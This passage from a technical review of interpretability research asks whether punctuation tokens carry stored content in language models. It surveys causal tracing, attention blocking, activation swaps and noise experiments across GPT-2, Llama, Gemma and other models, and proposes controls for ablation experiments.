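| 4. Frequency-matched words | do the same with words about as common as periods, such as "is" | not reported |
| 5. Several ablation values | compare zeros, averages and resampled activations | zeros only |
| 6. Content swaps | replace a boundary token's activation and check for the new answer | yes, but without a no-swap baseline |
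| 7. Several seeds | fine-tune the model again from different random seeds and repeat the tests | not reported |

Chauhan and colleagues varied how many ordinary tokens they kept beside GPT-2's question mark. This tests how extra tokens affect the question mark, but not whether an equal number of other tokens would have worked as well, so step 3 is still needed.

Nineteen random sets are a practical minimum for step 3. If boundary tokens are no different from other tokens, ablating them has a 1 in 20 chance of doing more damage than ablating any of the nineteen random sets. Random tokens differ from periods in frequency and position, so step 4 is also needed. The last word of each sentence is the closest match to the period in position. The University of Oxford's project outline also describes a plan to control for frequency and position when measuring attention to punctuation.

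The case for stored content is strong if resampling the periods does more damage than resampling almost any control set, and swapping them produces the answer that fits the new sentence. If only zeroing does damage, the cause is more likely an attention sink or an unfamiliar value. If resampling has no effect but swapping does, the model may have a backup, and the researcher should ablate the candidates together.

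Running every combination of 11 GPT-2 layers (leaving out the last), two tests, 21 token sets, three ablation values and five fine-tuned models would take 6,930 passes through the test set. The researcher can use fewer passes by first running the random sets with resampling on one fine-tuned model, then using the other ablation values and fine-tuned models only in layers where punctuation stands out. The researcher should choose those layers on one half of the prompts and test them on the other, since with so many comparisons a few layers will stand out by chance.

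## Answers held at names, entities and the last token

The passages about Harry and Ben state every fact the model needs, whereas a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" requires the model to supply "Paris" from its weights. Researchers have looked for the information behind both kinds of answer in models much larger than GPT-2 small, and their results suggest that it is mostly held at names, objects and the last token of the prompt.

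### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find out which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally, save all the activations and record the probability of "Paris".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" and run the prompt again. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, so the model loses much of the information about the subject and "Paris" becomes less likely.
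3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the normal run, such as the one at "Tower" in layer 15. Let the later layers continue from there.

The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored activation are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}.$$

If the probability of "Paris" is 80% in the normal run, 5% with noise and 45% after the restoration, the total effect is 75 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40. Restoring "Tower" recovers just over half of the probability lost to the noise. This is a milder test than keeping one activation and zeroing the rest, because the embeddings of "is in" stay intact. A large indirect effect means the activation is enough in combination with the other words.

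In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the last token of the prompt in the final layers also had a strong effect, a result Meng and colleagues called unsurprising. When they restored only what the MLPs had added at the last subject token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

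Like a period, the last token of a name is the first position that can draw on the whole unit it ends. But it is part of the name, so GPT-2 XL evidently doesn't need a separate marker to combine the information.

### Blocking attention

Causal tracing shows where information is, but not when it moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this movement by blocking attention between chosen positions. In every head, they set the attention score for the blocked position to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens, and left its activation intact. Because information can still get around a block, for instance if it moved in an earlier layer, they blocked several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

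One prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Across about 1,200 prompts per model, blocking the last token's attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words, such as "is owned", lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the drops in earlier layers. The last token apparently receives information about the relation first, and the model then uses it to get the right fact from the subject.

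However, the subject's last token doesn't hold "Apple" as a finished answer. Geva and colleagues converted its activation into scores for the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were related to the subject, but the correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average when attention extracted it. The answer ranked first in the update that attention then wrote to the prompt's last token. The attention heads must therefore do some of the recall.

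The position right after the subject contained far fewer related words than the subject's last token did. This method only approximates what an activation contains, but the result gives no evidence that a model automatically passes a summary of each unit to the next token.

### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose which layer to edit. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP so that the model produces a new fact for a given subject. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing works best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. For 652 facts in GPT-J, they compared the tracing effect in each layer with how well an edit to that layer worked.

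| What they used to predict the success of an edit | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing where tracing located a particular fact added only 0.1 percentage points to the variance explained. This may be partly because there was little left to explain, since ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But when they used other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. They reached the same conclusion when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

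They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and an edit in one of them can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing would still correctly show where the intact model carries the information. Likewise, even if a period is necessary in layer 4, editing that layer's weights may not be the best way to change the answer.

Newer experiments also suggest the parts of the network involved differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. At the last subject token, early MLPs were most important in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while early attention layers had the larger effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

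But the evidence about Qwen is mixed. Choe and colleagues also restored the subject's activation while keeping the noisy output of those attention layers. If attention were essential, the recovery should have shrunk, but it hardly did. They concluded that this second test hadn't suppressed attention enough. They then zeroed the updates of attention or the MLPs in five layers at a time, and the results supported their view that attention contributes more. The DeepSeek model adds little independent support because it shares Qwen's architecture. It is also not the DeepSeek-Coder model that Chauhan and colleagues tested.

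### Names and objects in the prompt

When a prompt mentions several people, the model has to keep track of which property belongs to whom, which researchers call binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied binding in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They swapped activations between pairs of prompts like these:

- Base prompt: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
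- Override prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They took the activation at the last token of the override prompt and inserted it at the last token of the base prompt. Each possible answer then indicates what the activation contained:

| Answer after the swap | What the activation contained |
|---|---|
| jam | a position: "the second pair" |
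| ale | the name in the question: "Ann" |
| pie | a pointer to the word "pie" |
| tea | nothing that changed the answer |

Position, the name and the pointer all affected the answers. In a list of 20 pairs, position was decisive for the first and last pairs but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the name and the pointer mattered more.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether "pie" came from a pointer or a copied answer by replacing "pie" in the override prompt with "cod", a word missing from the base prompt. In gemma-2-2b-it, an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, swapping the last token's activation in the usual layer did not produce "cod", but swapping it one layer later did, so the activation in the usual layer did not yet contain the answer.

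In the same model, the last token carried the binding information in layers 16 to 18. The tokens for the people and objects carried it in layers 6 to 12 for the pointer and 12 to 19 for position and name. Swapping activations at these tokens changed the answers almost as reliably as swapping those at the last token.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test punctuation separately, but their swaps provide some evidence about it. For example, a swap at the names and objects in layer 16 leaves each comma and period with the information it had already received from the original words. If the answer depended on those earlier copies, the swap would fail. Punctuation could still be involved if it received the new information and passed it on within the next few layers, but a direct route from the names and objects to the last token is a simpler explanation. If Chauhan and colleagues tested Gemma 2,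 this route might explain why swapping the first period had almost no effect.

The token after an entity can act as a backup for it. In gemma-2-2b-it, blocking attention from the last token to the entity named in the question, such as "medicine" in "Which box is the medicine in?", lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention only to the token after the entity lowered accuracy by one percentage point, but blocking both lowered it to 8%. The following token must therefore hold a partial copy of the entity's information, which matters mainly when the original is unavailable. In "Who loves pie?", the question mark could hold such a copy simply because it comes right after "pie".

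According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, earlier work found that models collect the information about a group of entities at the last entity in the group. In "Ben is purple.", the last entity would be "purple", not the period.

*Slot Machines* (2026) reports a similar division. The model it tested represents each entity at that entity's own tokens and puts a copy at the next entity's tokens. The copy helps with questions about order, such as who came after Alice. The attention heads read the original tokens for a question about one entity, such as "Is anyone tall?"

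The property's token matters too. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), gradually changing the activation at a word such as "Berlin" switched the model's predicted answer from one property to another as the activation crossed certain boundaries. The signal was strongest in about layers 10 to 20.

### How models look back

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this kind of information through a longer sequence of steps. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. The main experiments use 80 prompts that the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers correctly.

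Researchers found a pattern they call a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as "first character", to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to information the model may need later, and the other, the pointer, sits at a later token. When an attention head matches the pointer to the address, it retrieves the information stored there.

In Llama-3-70B, the character and container tokens carried the reference information in layers 20 to 34, and the drink tokens held addresses in layers 33 to 38. From layer 34, the final token of the prompt held a pointer to the correct drink, and after layer 56 it held the drink itself.

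The final token in these prompts is a colon. Suppose the original answer is "coffee", the second drink in its story, and the override prompt's answer is "tea", the first drink in its own story. Replacing the colon's activation with the one from the override prompt after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Doing so between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", the first drink in the original story, because in those layers the colon encoded only that the answer was the first drink.

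A sufficiency test on this colon should therefore fail in layers 34 to 52, because zeroing the drink tokens would leave the pointer nothing to retrieve. After layer 56 the test should succeed, but only because the model reads out its answer at the colon.

Prakash and colleagues also found layers in which they had to swap activations at two sets of tokens together to change the answer, although swapping either set alone worked in other layers. They added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" and found that swapping the activations at all tokens of these sentences changed the answer in layers 10 to 23. Swapping those of the question and answer instead worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, they had to swap both sets, because swapping only one left the pointer and the address mismatched. Swapping a period's activations could fail for the same reason, even if the period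 held information about its sentence.

### When earlier tokens stop mattering

Once the last token has retrieved the information needed for the answer, the earlier tokens should matter less. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested this by altering the activations at all earlier tokens. In the noise test, they replaced these activations in one layer with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled the numbers inside each vector. In the freeze test, they reused the earlier tokens' activations from one layer in all later layers.

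The experiments used three 32-layer models (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B) and a fourth model, Llemma-7B, for arithmetic. The table shows when accuracy returned to its normal level.

| Task | Model | Noise | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries (194 questions) | Llama2, Mistral, Yi | last 30% of layers | last 50% |
| Single-digit arithmetic (1,320 problems) | Llemma | last 10% | last 50% |
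| Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD, 1,000 questions) | Llama2 | after layers 25–27 | from layer 20 |
| | Yi | never fully | from layer 25 |
| | Mistral | never fully | after layer 30 |

The noise test is close to a sufficiency test that keeps only the current last token. For the capitals, the last token passed the noise test in roughly the top third of each model's layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also swapped activations to replace "Italy" with "France" in "What is the capital of Italy?" All three models answered "Paris" if the swap came early enough, but "Rome" if it came in about the last third of the layers.

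Other tasks need the earlier tokens in later layers too. On SQuAD, where the answer is a span of the given paragraph, noise lowered Mistral's and Yi's accuracy even when added in the highest layers. On 100 news articles, noise made Llama2's and Mistral's summaries substantially worse. Copying from a long text may require repeated access to its words, whereas the model can retrieve a capital once and then output it.

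When the researchers skipped attention from a given layer on, arithmetic fell to chance whichever layer they started from. Llemma had passed the noise test in the last 10% of its layers, but noise at the earlier tokens still lets the last token attend to itself. Skipping attention prevents this, which may explain the difference. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that on questions with three correct answers, the last token's attention to itself raised the scores of all three late in the model, from layer 28 on.

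### Why the question mark may be an ordinary last token

These results offer a simple explanation for why GPT-2's final question mark is sufficient from layer 7 on. If GPT-2 reads out its answer at the question mark, the necessary information has to reach that position at some point, as it would for any other final token. In the last layer, the other positions no longer affect the answer, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments show that they can stop affecting it many layers earlier.

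The timing is also similar across models. In GPT-2, the question mark is sufficient in every layer after the first eight of twelve (67% of the way through). Llama-3-70B retrieves its answer between layers 52 and 56 of 80 (65% to 70%), and gemma-2-2b-it starts retrieving after layer 18 of 26 (about 70%). These figures come from different tests, and results on arithmetic show that the timing can vary a lot with the task, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence. Still, explaining the GPT-2 figure doesn't require a special role for punctuation.

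The question mark's success in layer 4 fits this pattern less well, because GPT-2 has completed only 42% of its layers at that point. To test whether punctuation matters, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of the model to answer at a question mark and another to answer at a neutral word. Punctuation probably matters if the question mark becomes sufficient several layers earlier than the word.

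### Locations by type of question

The table lists the layers with the clearest effects. A study that altered only names or only commas can't rule out a role for the other tokens.

| Question type | Method | Tokens implicated | Layers | Models | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact learned in training | causal tracing | last token of the subject | peak at layer 15 of 48 | GPT-2 XL | Meng and colleagues |
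| Fact learned in training | attention blocking | subject, read by the last token | middle to upper | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Geva and colleagues |
| Who has or likes what | activation swaps | people and objects, then the last token | 6–19, then 16–18, of 26 | gemma-2-2b-it | Gur-Arieh and colleagues |
| What a character believes | activation swaps | characters and containers, then drinks, then the final colon | 20–34, then 33–38, then from 34, of 80 | Llama-3-70B | Prakash and colleagues |
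| Capital of a country | noise at earlier tokens | last token is enough | last 30% of 32 | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | Ben-Artzy and Schwartz |
| Single-digit arithmetic | noise at earlier tokens | last token is enough | last 10% | Llemma-7B | Ben-Artzy and Schwartz |
| Rules and facts in a passage | zeroing | periods, then the question mark | 0–4, then 7–11, of 12 | GPT-2 small | Chauhan and colleagues |
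| Sentiment of a review | removing one direction | commas, among other tokens | all layers at once | Pythia-2.8b | Tigges and colleagues |
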